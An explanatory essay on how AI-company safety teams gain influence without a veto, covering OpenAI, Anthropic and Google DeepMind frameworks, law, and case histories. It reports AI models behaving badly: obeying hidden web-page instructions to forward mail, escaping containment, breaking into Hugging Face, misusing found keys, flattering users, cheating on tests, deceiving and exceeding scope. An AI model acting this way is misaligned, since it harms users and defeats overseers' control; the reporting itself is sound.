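# How safety teams inside AI companies gain influence without a veto

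## Who decides in an AI company, and what a safety team can do without a veto

A safety team in an AI company works to find and reduce harm from the company's products or models. Such teams have many names, including preparedness, alignment, safeguards and responsibility. Their members test models before release, build filters and monitors, write rules about what a model should refuse, and advise the people who decide whether to launch. Most of these teams have no veto, either because they have no formal right to stop a launch or a training run or because others can simply override their decision.

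OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) each publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that ties dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. Outsiders can learn a good deal from these documents about who formally makes the final decision, but a safety team that can only advise can have a great deal of influence on that decision or almost none.

### A launch dispute from finding to decision

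In an invented example, a company plans to release an assistant that can read a user's email and browse the web. Three weeks before the release date, a tester on the safety team hides instructions in a web page and asks the assistant to summarise the page. In 4 of 200 trials, the assistant obeys the hidden text and forwards private mail to a stranger. The tester writes this up for the launch review, the check the company requires before releasing a product or model, and recommends a four-week delay to train the behaviour out.

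The product team objects. It builds and ships the assistant, and its superiors judge it on the assistant's success. Its lead replies that the web page was contrived, that 2% is a low rate, and that customers' contracts already include the launch date. Neither team can order the other to back down, so they escalate the dispute, which means taking it to someone more senior for a decision. Two vice-presidents meet and also disagree. The chief executive then hears both sides for half an hour. She launches the assistant on the planned date with email forwarding switched off, and tells the safety team she will switch it on once they can show her that the fix works.

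The safety team could have ended the matter at the launch review if it had held a veto. It still got part of what it wanted because the chief executive trusted the tester's earlier reports and somebody had a compromise ready, two factors outside the company's formal rules.

What happens afterwards tests the team's independence, meaning its ability to choose what to examine, report unwelcome findings and object without losing budget, access or position. Suppose the product lead stops inviting the tester to design meetings, or the safety team never gets the new posts that the product budget was supposed to fund. Nobody has overruled the team, but the next tester will be more reluctant to hide text in a web page as a test.

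### OpenAI's rules

The real rules at OpenAI have more stages and the same person at the end. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a finding about a dangerous capability travels like this:

1. Staff run automated tests on a new model, with scores fixed in advance that count as a warning, and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report.
2. The group, a set of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can also ask for a "deep dive", such as tests by outside experts.
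3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways in which severe harm could come about, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains.
4. The group recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes stronger ones or a narrower release.
5. OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, accepts or rejects the recommendation and makes the go/no-go decision.
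6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports. The board may reverse it.

The staff who find a problem are therefore two steps away from the person who decides, and the Safety Advisory Group is one step away. OpenAI's framework lets leadership decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster" a decision by stalling. Leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair, and members serve one-year terms. OpenAI did not name the members when it published these rules in April 2025, as *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* noted at the time.

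The Safety Advisory Group has the final say on some smaller questions. It approves the threat models, which are written accounts of how a capability could lead to disaster, and decides doubtful cases about whether the framework covers a model. Those coverage decisions matter because a launch outside the framework isn't reviewed under it. But the framework covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The invented email assistant would never reach the group, so a dispute about it would go through ordinary management.

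At OpenAI, a board committee above the executives has something close to a veto. The company said in September 2024 that its Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed, and its October 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware confirmed that the committee could halt releases. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, has left it. But its members are directors who depend on staff and executives to tell them what they might need to stop.

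These rules date from April 2025 and were under revision in late 2026. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Then an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, where developers share AI models, during testing, and early evidence suggested that another model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capability. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would "evolve" the framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still used the framework's thresholds in September, and in November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards from research through to release. The company also reorganised its safety staff that summer. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026)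 relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the preparedness team in July, though OpenAI disputed this.

Astra also shows how much a rule that sounds firm can leave to the chief executive's judgement. The 2025 text of OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development of a model with Critical cyber capability until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August OpenAI reported a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and kept its largest planned run on hold, while some Astra training went on under tighter controls. On 3 September it released Astra as its first model at the Critical level, with stronger safeguards. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group gives an opinion on whether safeguards are good enough, and the chief executive or a delegate decides.

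### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as in force since 8 July 2026. It also lists a separate policy on reporting breaches and on retaliation against those who report them. Earlier versions of the framework, since superseded, show the division of labour most clearly. They committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, who decided jointly with the chief executive whether a model's safeguards sufficed. Version 3.2, in April 2026, strengthened an outside check by authorising the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects board members, to request an external review of the company's risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026).

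The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework has internal councils approve a response plan when a model nears a dangerous capability. A council may not be able to hold out against the company's executives, though. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reports that it "remains unclear which internal body can halt deployment independently of executive leadership".

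| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Responsible Scaling Officer, with staff and outside reviewers | Internal safety councils |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together (older versions) | Councils approve response plans; their power against executives is unclear |
| Who can check the decision | Board and its safety committee, which can halt a release | Board; the trust can request external review of risk reports | No clearly independent body, according to the Future of Life Institute |

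The older Anthropic rule comes closest to giving a safety official a share in the decision. How much influence this gives the official depends on what happens when the two decision-makers disagree and on who appoints the official.

### What the law requires

Two sets of rules now require large AI companies to write down who is responsible for risk, but neither requires them to give a safety team a veto.

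The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 is the more detailed of the two. Companies sign it voluntarily and use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security commits them to allocate four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk, the Code's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. Oversight belongs with a board committee or another independent body. Ownership, meaning the day-to-day management of a risk, belongs with executives and the managers under them. Support and monitoring belongs with at least one senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development. Assurance, a check on whether the arrangement works, belongs with someone like a head of internal audit. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and must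 foster a culture in which employees can challenge decisions about risk.

The rule against combining the risk post with a product post most directly affects independence, since it keeps the person who monitors risk from also being responsible for the release date. The rule does not settle what happens when that person objects and the chief executive disagrees.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, the internal governance practices that ensure staff carry it out. The law leaves the design of those practices to the company. It protects employees who assess or manage the gravest risks from retaliation if they report a serious danger, and it requires large developers to run an anonymous channel for such reports. Developers must also follow the framework they publish,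 and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties if they don't. A company that wrote a veto into its framework would be legally bound to respect it for as long as it stayed there, which may be one reason for companies to hesitate to include one.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, responds to both regimes. It makes one subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for compliance in California. Another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, is responsible in the EU, where its board oversees systemic risk. The framework's threshold for harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, is far lower than the Preparedness Framework's. However, OpenAI still refers readers to its 2025 decision rules for who approves a launch. The law has added overseers and paperwork, but the chief executive still decides whether to launch.

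### Two routes to influence

A safety team that cannot stop a launch needs other sources of influence, and the two main ones are mandate and usefulness. Influence by mandate comes from leaders who order others to cooperate with the safety team and back it in disputes. In the invented company, the chief executive might announce that no assistant ships until the safety team has tested it for hidden instructions, and then hold to that when a product lead complains. Influence by usefulness comes from supplying tools, advice or labour that product teams want and cannot easily get elsewhere. The same safety team might build a filter that strips hidden instructions out of web pages, which the product lead would then ask for months before the launch review.

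Most teams rely on some mix of a leader's mandate and their own usefulness. The mandate lasts only while the leader pays attention to it, whereas a useful team keeps its influence for as long as others need its work. Sociologists have a fairly exact account of this second kind of influence.

Richard Emerson, an American sociologist, set it out in 1962 in *Power-Dependence Relations*. His starting point was that power belongs to a relationship and never to a person alone: A has power over B to the extent that B depends on A. In his notation,

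P(A over B) = D(B on A).

A team's dependence on another team rises with how much it values what that team supplies, and falls with how easily it can get the same thing elsewhere. Two teams can also depend on each other. For example, a product team may depend on the safety team for a filter, while the safety team depends on the product team for early access to the model.

At a hypothetical AI company, every new product waited six weeks while reviewers read sample outputs by hand, until the safety team built a filter that removed the wait. The safety team now asks a product lead for three extra weeks to test how the product handles conversations about self-harm. The lead reluctantly agrees, because falling out with the team could mean going back to the six-week queue. Then a vendor starts to sell an equally good filter that takes one week to install. When the safety team next asks for three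 weeks, the lead can refuse, because replacing the team's filter would delay the product by only one week. The team has less influence because the lead has a better alternative, even though its staff are as skilled as before and their worry about self-harm is as well founded.

Emerson also described four ways the dependent side of a lopsided relationship can restore the balance, and product teams that depend on a safety team can be expected to use them. The dependent side can learn to care less about what the stronger side provides, or find another supplier. It can join with others to cut off the stronger side's alternatives. Or it can give the stronger side something to value in return, such as status. This last move is the hardest for a safety team to notice. If product leads praise its members, credit them at launches and support their promotions, the team has something to lose by objecting.

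In 1971, David Hickson and four colleagues applied the idea to departments within organisations in *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power*. They asked why some departments have more power than their place on the organisation chart would suggest. They argued that a department gains power when it copes with an uncertainty that troubles the others, when nobody else can do so, and when its work is central. Work is central, in their sense, if it connects to many other departments and if the organisation's output would suffer quickly and badly without it.

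Hickson's group drew on Michel Crozier's study of French state tobacco factories, where machine breakdowns were the one event that managers could not schedule. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, which gave them power far above their rank. They protected that power by explaining their repairs to nobody, and written instructions for the machines disappeared. When Hickson's group tested the theory in 1974 on 28 departments in seven manufacturing organisations, coping with uncertainty mattered most to a department's power. The sample was small and came from a different industry, so the ranking of factors deserves less weight than the mechanism.

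According to the theory, people gain power by coping with uncertainty, but a safety team's finding, such as 4 in 200, adds to a product lead's uncertainty. A tester who also brings a fix is in a stronger position than one who brings only the finding. Under the theory, power also depends on how quickly work suffers when a team stops. Products suffer the same day if the staff who run a content filter stop work, but the next launch still goes ahead on time if the team that stops is studying a danger two years away. The theory therefore predicts little power for those researchers, however important the danger is. The maintenance workers stayed indispensable by keeping their knowledge to themselves, but a safety team can hardly do the same, since it wants every engineer to know how to avoid the harm.

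### Would a veto help?

If influence without a veto is this fragile, the natural remedy is to grant one. The Future of Life Institute asks OpenAI, in a single line, to remove leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. The likely reasoning is that a chief executive answers for revenue and for the race with competitors, while much of the harm from a bad launch falls on people outside the company. An adviser must also win the argument again each time, usually close to a deadline. A veto works even when nobody uses it, because product teams that expect a refusal fix the problem earlier. The institute's reviewers add some evidence that leaders' own promises are unreliable. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds.

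Giving a safety post a veto can affect who is appointed to it. At OpenAI, leadership picks the members of the Safety Advisory Group each year. It would have a much stronger reason to choose agreeable people if members could block launches instead of only advising against them. A persuasive expert without a veto may therefore do more good than a compliant person with one. The expert may also hear more of engineers' early doubts, since engineers have a reason to keep those doubts from someone who could block their work.

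Whether a veto stops more faulty launches than advice does depends on who holds it and how often leaders listen to advisers. Suppose ten launches have a serious fault. An expert adviser without a veto objects to nine and persuades leaders in six cases. A veto holder chosen for being agreeable objects to only three but stops all three, so the adviser does better. If leaders rarely listen and the adviser persuades them in only two cases, the veto holder does better. The veto is more effective when the share of faults its holder would stop exceeds the share an adviser would catch multiplied by the share of objections leaders accept. The argument against a veto is therefore weaker in companies whose leaders are less willing to take advice, which are also the companies where outsiders would most want one. AI companies do not publish these rates, so both sides argue from impressions of particular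 executives.

There are two more reasons a veto may not be enough. OpenAI's leadership also has the final say over changes to the company's framework, on which the Safety Advisory Group again only makes recommendations, so leadership could remove a veto written into it. A safety team also can't use a veto to stop a problem nobody has found. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the model that broke into Hugging Face was running without monitoring because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI had underestimated what it could do.

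OpenAI's response to that failure included a much narrower stopping power, which covers individual workloads but not launch decisions. Its new monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In a launch dispute, by contrast, the release date usually stands if doubts remain. A company can grant this narrower power more easily because a paused training job can resume the same afternoon.

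For launch decisions, one possible remedy for the appointment problem is to have someone other than the executives choose the person who would restrain them. OpenAI gives its directors the power to halt a release for roughly this reason. Anthropic's trust now approves the outside reviewers of risk reports, though this doesn't let it stop a launch. European law goes further by barring companies from dismissing data protection officers for doing their job, though these officers too can only advise.

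## OpenAI: safety teams created and reorganised from the top

Since 2023 OpenAI's leaders have repeatedly created a safety team, announced it with a public promise, and later moved its work elsewhere. These teams are a good test of how much influence a mandate from leaders provides, because they had few other sources of influence. In 2024 and 2025 the mandate gave little influence to staff whose concerns conflicted with a product. In 2026 safety findings delayed training runs and a release, though mostly in the weeks after serious incidents.

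### Superalignment and the 20% promise

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team with four years to work out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who ran its alignment research, led the team. OpenAI promised them 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over the four years. This was a large promise to a research team because every other team also wanted the specialised chips needed to train and test models.

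The wording of OpenAI's 20% compute pledge let leaders give much less than the headline suggested. The 20% applied to the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so it was a fixed amount. If the company had owned 100,000 chips then and a million some years later, the team's 20,000 would have shrunk from 20% of the total to 2%. OpenAI also published no yearly schedule, so leaders could refuse a request in any month and still say that the remaining compute would come later.

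Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that its computing power never came near the promised 20%. These people were anonymous, but Leike's public account agrees with theirs. When he resigned that month, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's priorities for some time, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI then dissolved the team, ten months after announcing it, and moved its remaining members to other research groups, while Leike went to Anthropic.

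By then Sutskever, the team's most senior backer, had lost much of his own influence. He had voted with other directors to remove Altman in November 2023. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever gave up his board seat and later resigned in the same week as Leike. There is no public evidence that anyone withheld chips from the team because of the failed removal. But a team that relies on a leader's backing has a problem when that leader falls out with the chief executive, however good its research is.

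Leike's earlier work at OpenAI had a very different reception. In 2022 he helped train a language model to follow instructions by rewarding the answers that people rated highly. OpenAI used the same method to build ChatGPT, and could not have shipped its main product without it. Superalignment studied systems that did not exist yet, so no product would have stopped working if the team had received no chips. Hickson's theory predicts little power for a team in that position.

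### Preparedness and its changes of head

The Preparedness team had a firmer place in the company's rules. OpenAI set it up in late 2023 to test whether its models could contribute to catastrophes, such as a biological attack, and to plan safeguards. The Preparedness Framework tied launch decisions to the results of these tests, so leaders needed somebody to produce them. But the people leading the work kept changing.

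| When | Who led the work | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Aleksander Mądry, a professor at MIT | OpenAI created the team |
| July 2024 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, with Tejal Patwardhan running daily operations | OpenAI moved Mądry to research on AI reasoning |
| Spring 2025 | Several teams, with governance under the Safety Advisory Group | Candela left the post to work on healthcare applications |
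| February 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro, previously at Anthropic | OpenAI filled the post again |
| July 2026 | Research leaders for separate risks, reporting to Saachi Jain, head of safety | OpenAI reorganised the work |

Mądry and Candela each held the post for less than a year, and OpenAI did not publicly announce either departure. Candela described his move as a return to hands-on work after many years of management, so it need not reflect a dispute. Even so, each new head has to earn the chief executive's trust anew, and an adviser without a veto depends mostly on that trust for influence. Altman advertised for a new head in December 2025, at a salary of $555,000 plus equity, and in February announced that Scandinaro had taken the job.

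The reorganisation came within six months of that appointment. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July 2026, weeks after its models had broken into Hugging Face. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), citing the newspaper, reports that senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk. The company described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

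OpenAI rejects the word "disbanded". A spokesperson told Constantin that the team still existed and that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. OpenAI says safety work is now built into model development. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Both sides agree that different senior people are now responsible for different risks, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team.

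Constantin thinks the change means that "no single team now holds the whole picture". A single head of preparedness can tell the chief executive that a model is too dangerous overall, even if no one risk looks decisive, and everyone knows whom to blame if nobody raises the alarm. On the other hand, a biologist who works alongside the people training a model may notice a problem months before a separate team would have received the model to test, but may also find it harder to object to the work of close colleagues. Much depends on who sets these specialists' budgets and judges their performance. OpenAI's statement, which did not mention Scandinaro, said that they report to Jain. This is somewhat reassuring, because Jain is a safety executive rather than a product executive.

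On 6 August, about a week after the reported disbanding, OpenAI concluded from its tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra, its next model. This one piece of early evidence shows that the company could still make a finding against its commercial interests under the new arrangement. However, the staff who ran those tests probably designed many of them before July, and a reorganisation that weakens a team may take longer than a week to show its effects.

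### April 2025: testers' doubts against users' approval

In April 2025, OpenAI launched a disputed update to GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT at the time. The new version turned out to be sycophantic, praising bad ideas and telling users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company made the launch decision.

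1. OpenAI trained the update with several changes at once. One was an extra reward based on whether users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer. The company later concluded that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.
2. The update did well on the standard tests. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new version while others keep the old one, and the results suggested that users liked it.
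3. Expert testers, who talk to each model before launch, were less happy. Some said that its behaviour felt slightly off, and they were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so they had no score to point to.
4. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable numbers and launched the update, which reached users on 24 and 25 April.
5. Over the following weekend, users posted examples of absurd praise. On 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began to restore the old version.

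OpenAI called its decision "the wrong call", but wrote only that "we" decided and named nobody. In November 2025 the New York Times reported, from interviews with employees, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the new version too eager to flatter and had set up an internal channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had said that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was, but in both, staff had doubts before the launch and OpenAI went with the user metrics.

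The decision may have looked more reasonable at the time than it does in hindsight. If expert testers say something feels off about most updates, and most of those updates turn out fine, a leader who relies on the metrics will usually be right. OpenAI has not published how often its testers raise such doubts. The testers were still at a disadvantage, because the product side had measured what it cared about and they had not. The Preparedness Framework did not help them either, since flattery falls well short of "severe harm".

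OpenAI changed its launch rules the following month. It now requires explicit approval of a model's behaviour before each launch, and it treats problems such as deception, hallucination, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch. It promised to block launches based on testers' impressions even when A/B tests look good. It also added sycophancy to its launch tests and planned to let volunteers try models early. These changes gave testers better evidence and a recognised reason to object. OpenAI did not say who would decide if a tester and a product lead disagreed again.

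### The summer 2026 pause

*OpenAI Paces the Frontier* says OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019 over fears of misuse, and later delayed GPT-4 for seven months of testing. But until the summer of 2026, the company had never announced restrictions on its own training because of safety concerns.

The restrictions began after the Hugging Face breach in July. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Staff then reviewed each workload and decided which could safely resume. For two weeks the company also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. It used the time to attack its own research systems in search of weaknesses and to monitor more of its training.

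When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, it cited the breach and the evidence about Astra's hacking ability. The dates suggest that the breach came first. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) places the start of the pause in July. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra only on the evening before it published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) on 7 August, so that conclusion cannot have started the pause. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". That may be true of the permanent safeguards, some of which respond to Astra, but it is hard to apply to the two-week pause.

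The Astra finding itself led OpenAI to pause every internal use of the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, and to begin monitoring all uses in which Astra had access to tools. The company was following its framework's rule for Critical models. Such a rule helps a safety team because leaders agree to it before they know which model it will delay. By August the evaluators only had to show that Astra might have crossed the Critical threshold, and didn't have to persuade anyone that crossing it was serious. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was proud the company was "erring on the side of caution" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*).

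It is less clear who ordered the pause. Altman announced it, and in an interview for Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash* he defended the slowdown, saying that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum". Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained it to reporters. OpenAI's posts about the episode use "we" and mention neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the board's safety committee. The company's two most prominent people publicly backed the decision, which looks like a mandate from the outside. But outsiders cannot tell whether a safety team had to argue for the pause or whether the breach frightened the executives enough that they needed no persuading.

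Altman and Pachocki also accepted real drawbacks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that neither company was stopping, but OpenAI was holding back some of its work while Anthropic, a close competitor, carried on. Axios reported that Anthropic saw no need for a similar pause because it said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing power used by the workloads it covered.

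The number happens to match the one OpenAI promised Superalignment, but it is a share of something else. The more important difference is how OpenAI provides the computing power. Superalignment had to ask for chips and compete with every other team that wanted them, so leaders could refuse its requests without stopping any other work. The monitoring is required when the most capable models run with tools in training and evaluation, so a research team starting such a run has to provide the computing power for monitoring it. A safety team with a requirement like this doesn't have to keep arguing for computing power, although leaders can still relax the requirement.

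OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August, ten days after announcing that the run was on hold, and released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) justified the release with new tests. One test, based on the breach, gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around them. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated in 56% of trials when its normal safeguards were off, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of the forbidden hacking requests in a set designed to get past its safeguards, up from 59% for the earlier model. The safety finding led to a short delay and stronger safeguards, but it did not stop the release, which the framework allowed if the safeguards were good enough.

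A mandate could not have helped with the part of the problem that leaders did not understand. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that some staff had seen warning signs in late May, but that the leaders who handled the first response in July did not see their significance. Employees need a way to get an odd observation to someone who can interpret it, because a chief executive's backing does not help if the chief executive never hears about the observation.

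### A second pause and a withheld model

The new controls soon faced a test on 20 September, when an internal research model found a gap in the filtering meant to keep it offline and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If the alert was serious enough to fall under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, the staff had the authority to stop the run but used it about two hours late.

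On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had again paused training of its latest models. The pause also covered evaluations and the use of its most capable models with tools. The company said it would resume only after checking its fixes and trying to break them in further tests. It planned to start a new training run with better alignment rather than continue training the model that had escaped.

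OpenAI's incident report attributes the pause to the escape. Condon notes that the announcement came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. In one case, agents found developer keys and used them to get government data. Lawmakers were already pressing AI companies to slow down. These pressures make it hard to credit the pause to the safety staff alone, although the staff had to find and report the escape before anyone could act on it.

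The clearest case of a safety finding that stopped a launch came three days later. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, as a successor to the Astra it had launched a few weeks earlier. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan, and OpenAI confirmed it. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that Jain told reporters the model showed high levels of deception and tended to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. Kanchwala (2026) adds in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether the model stayed within its authorised scope and one of whether it reported its own actions truthfully.

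In April 2025 testers could only say that a model felt wrong, while results from real users were favourable. In September 2026 safety staff had numbers showing that a new model was worse than the old one in two specific respects. OpenAI's rules from May 2025 had also named deception as a reason to block a launch. There is no public account of the company applying those rules here, but the case fits them well. Comparing a model with its predecessor also makes it hard for a product team to call the standard arbitrary, since the company has already met it once.

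Comparing a new model with its predecessor is a weak safeguard if the predecessor is dangerous. On the day OpenAI confirmed its decision, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published troubling results for the Astra model already on sale. In simulations, that model had carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, and some of these attacks used fake identities to deceive software developers. The institute said the model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, cites these results as a reason not to be too comforted by OpenAI's restraint.

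Jain explained the decision in public, but it is not clear from these reports who made it. If it went through the Preparedness Framework, the decision was up to Altman or someone he had chosen. Jain may have persuaded him, or the test results may have been bad enough that nobody wanted to defend the launch. No incident involving GPT-6.1 seems to have forced OpenAI to act, so this is better evidence of safety staff's influence than either of the pauses, although it was also a very bad week to release a model that was more likely to exceed its instructions.

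Withholding GPT-6.1 was expensive for OpenAI in the short run. The company was about to hold DevDay, its annual developer event, and Jackson notes that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. He credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that governments should have the power to make such decisions, because OpenAI has strong financial reasons to decide differently next time and its competitors may not be as careful. OpenAI limited its loss by keeping the underlying base model for later versions. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, seven weeks after the company confirmed that it was withholding GPT-6.1.

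### Assessors from outside

In the same month OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations that would assess its work from inside the company: Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models; METR, which also has staff working inside Anthropic; Goodfire, which examines the internal workings of models; and Transluce. In September, Transluce had publicly embarrassed OpenAI by reporting that agents apparently from the company had tried to hack into a US Department of Education website.

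According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its findings independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. The assessors could give the board's safety committee a view of the company's risks that doesn't come from its executives or their staff, which the committee otherwise lacks. OpenAI's leaders also cannot move the head of METR to a different job the way they moved Mądry. But they control how much the assessors can see, and may give them less access after an unwelcome report.

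## Google DeepMind: a safety team that works through advice and ready-made tools

Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team cannot stop a launch, and its head, Rohin Shah, thinks a veto is the wrong thing to ask about. The team studies the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Neel Nanda, who reports to Shah, leads research on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Rob Wiblin interviewed Nanda in July 2025 and Shah on 4 December 2025 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Both men argue that safety teams can gain influence by being useful, though they were describing their own jobs and Shah stressed that he spoke only for himself.

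Shah told 80,000 Hours that his team's role is "advisory". If he opposed a launch and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, disagreed, Pichai's decision would stand. Shah would first take his objection to his manager, Anca Dragan, a former head of safety who now co-leads Gemini's post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. If she agreed with him, she would take it one level higher and recommend against the launch. He gave no example of such an objection stopping a launch. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), an internal Responsibility and Safety Council made the release decisions for that model, but on Shah's account Pichai could presumably overrule the council too.

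Dragan's position helps Shah because the first person to hear his objection understands it and has real power over Gemini. But she also shares responsibility for making Gemini a good product. The EU's Code of Practice tries to keep the executive who monitors risk from also having that kind of product responsibility. A company can comply by giving the monitoring post to someone else, but Shah's objections would still go first to Dragan, who wants the model to succeed.

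### Why so few safety changes get through

Shah thinks the many people who worry about AI and see the companies as opponents would make better predictions if they treated a company as apathetic. He doesn't believe Google DeepMind is literally apathetic, and he points out that it has funded an AGI safety team since before he joined, without being obliged to. He suggests the assumption because Gemini is hard to change. The company has to produce a single set of model weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a model behaves, that meets perhaps a hundred requirements at once. The model must follow instructions, run fast, speak many languages and behave safely, and a change meant to improve one of these can damage another that nobody was thinking about.

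Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safety change has an independent 2% chance of spoiling each of 100 other properties. The chance that it spoils none of them is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13%. In the other 87% of cases, somebody has to find and repair the damage, usually with a launch approaching. Shah says that the company can therefore make only a few safety changes at a time. Filters outside the model are easier to change because they don't change the weights, but they can't fix everything.

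A hostile company needs pressure, but Shah advises people to show an apathetic one exactly what to do and why it won't hurt anything else. His hiring follows from this approach. In Wiblin's summary of the interview, the bottleneck is implementation rather than ideas. Shah increasingly wants engineers who will get the obvious method working in Gemini rather than look for the ideal one and write a paper about it.

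Shah's explanation is plausible but hard to test from outside. When Google turns down a safety change, the result looks the same whether its engineers were busy or its executives didn't want the change. Someone at Google also decides which few changes get the engineers' time, and a company that cared more about safety could choose more safety changes.

### Nanda's four tests

Nanda's group includes a team, run by Arthur Conmy, that builds interpretability tools for use in Gemini itself. From that work he drew four things that matter to the people who decide whether a frontier model will use a safety technique:

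1. Effectiveness. Does the technique solve the problem, and is it a problem that the decision-makers care about?
2. Side effects. Does it make the model worse at anything else? Nanda says that academic papers often fail to check this.
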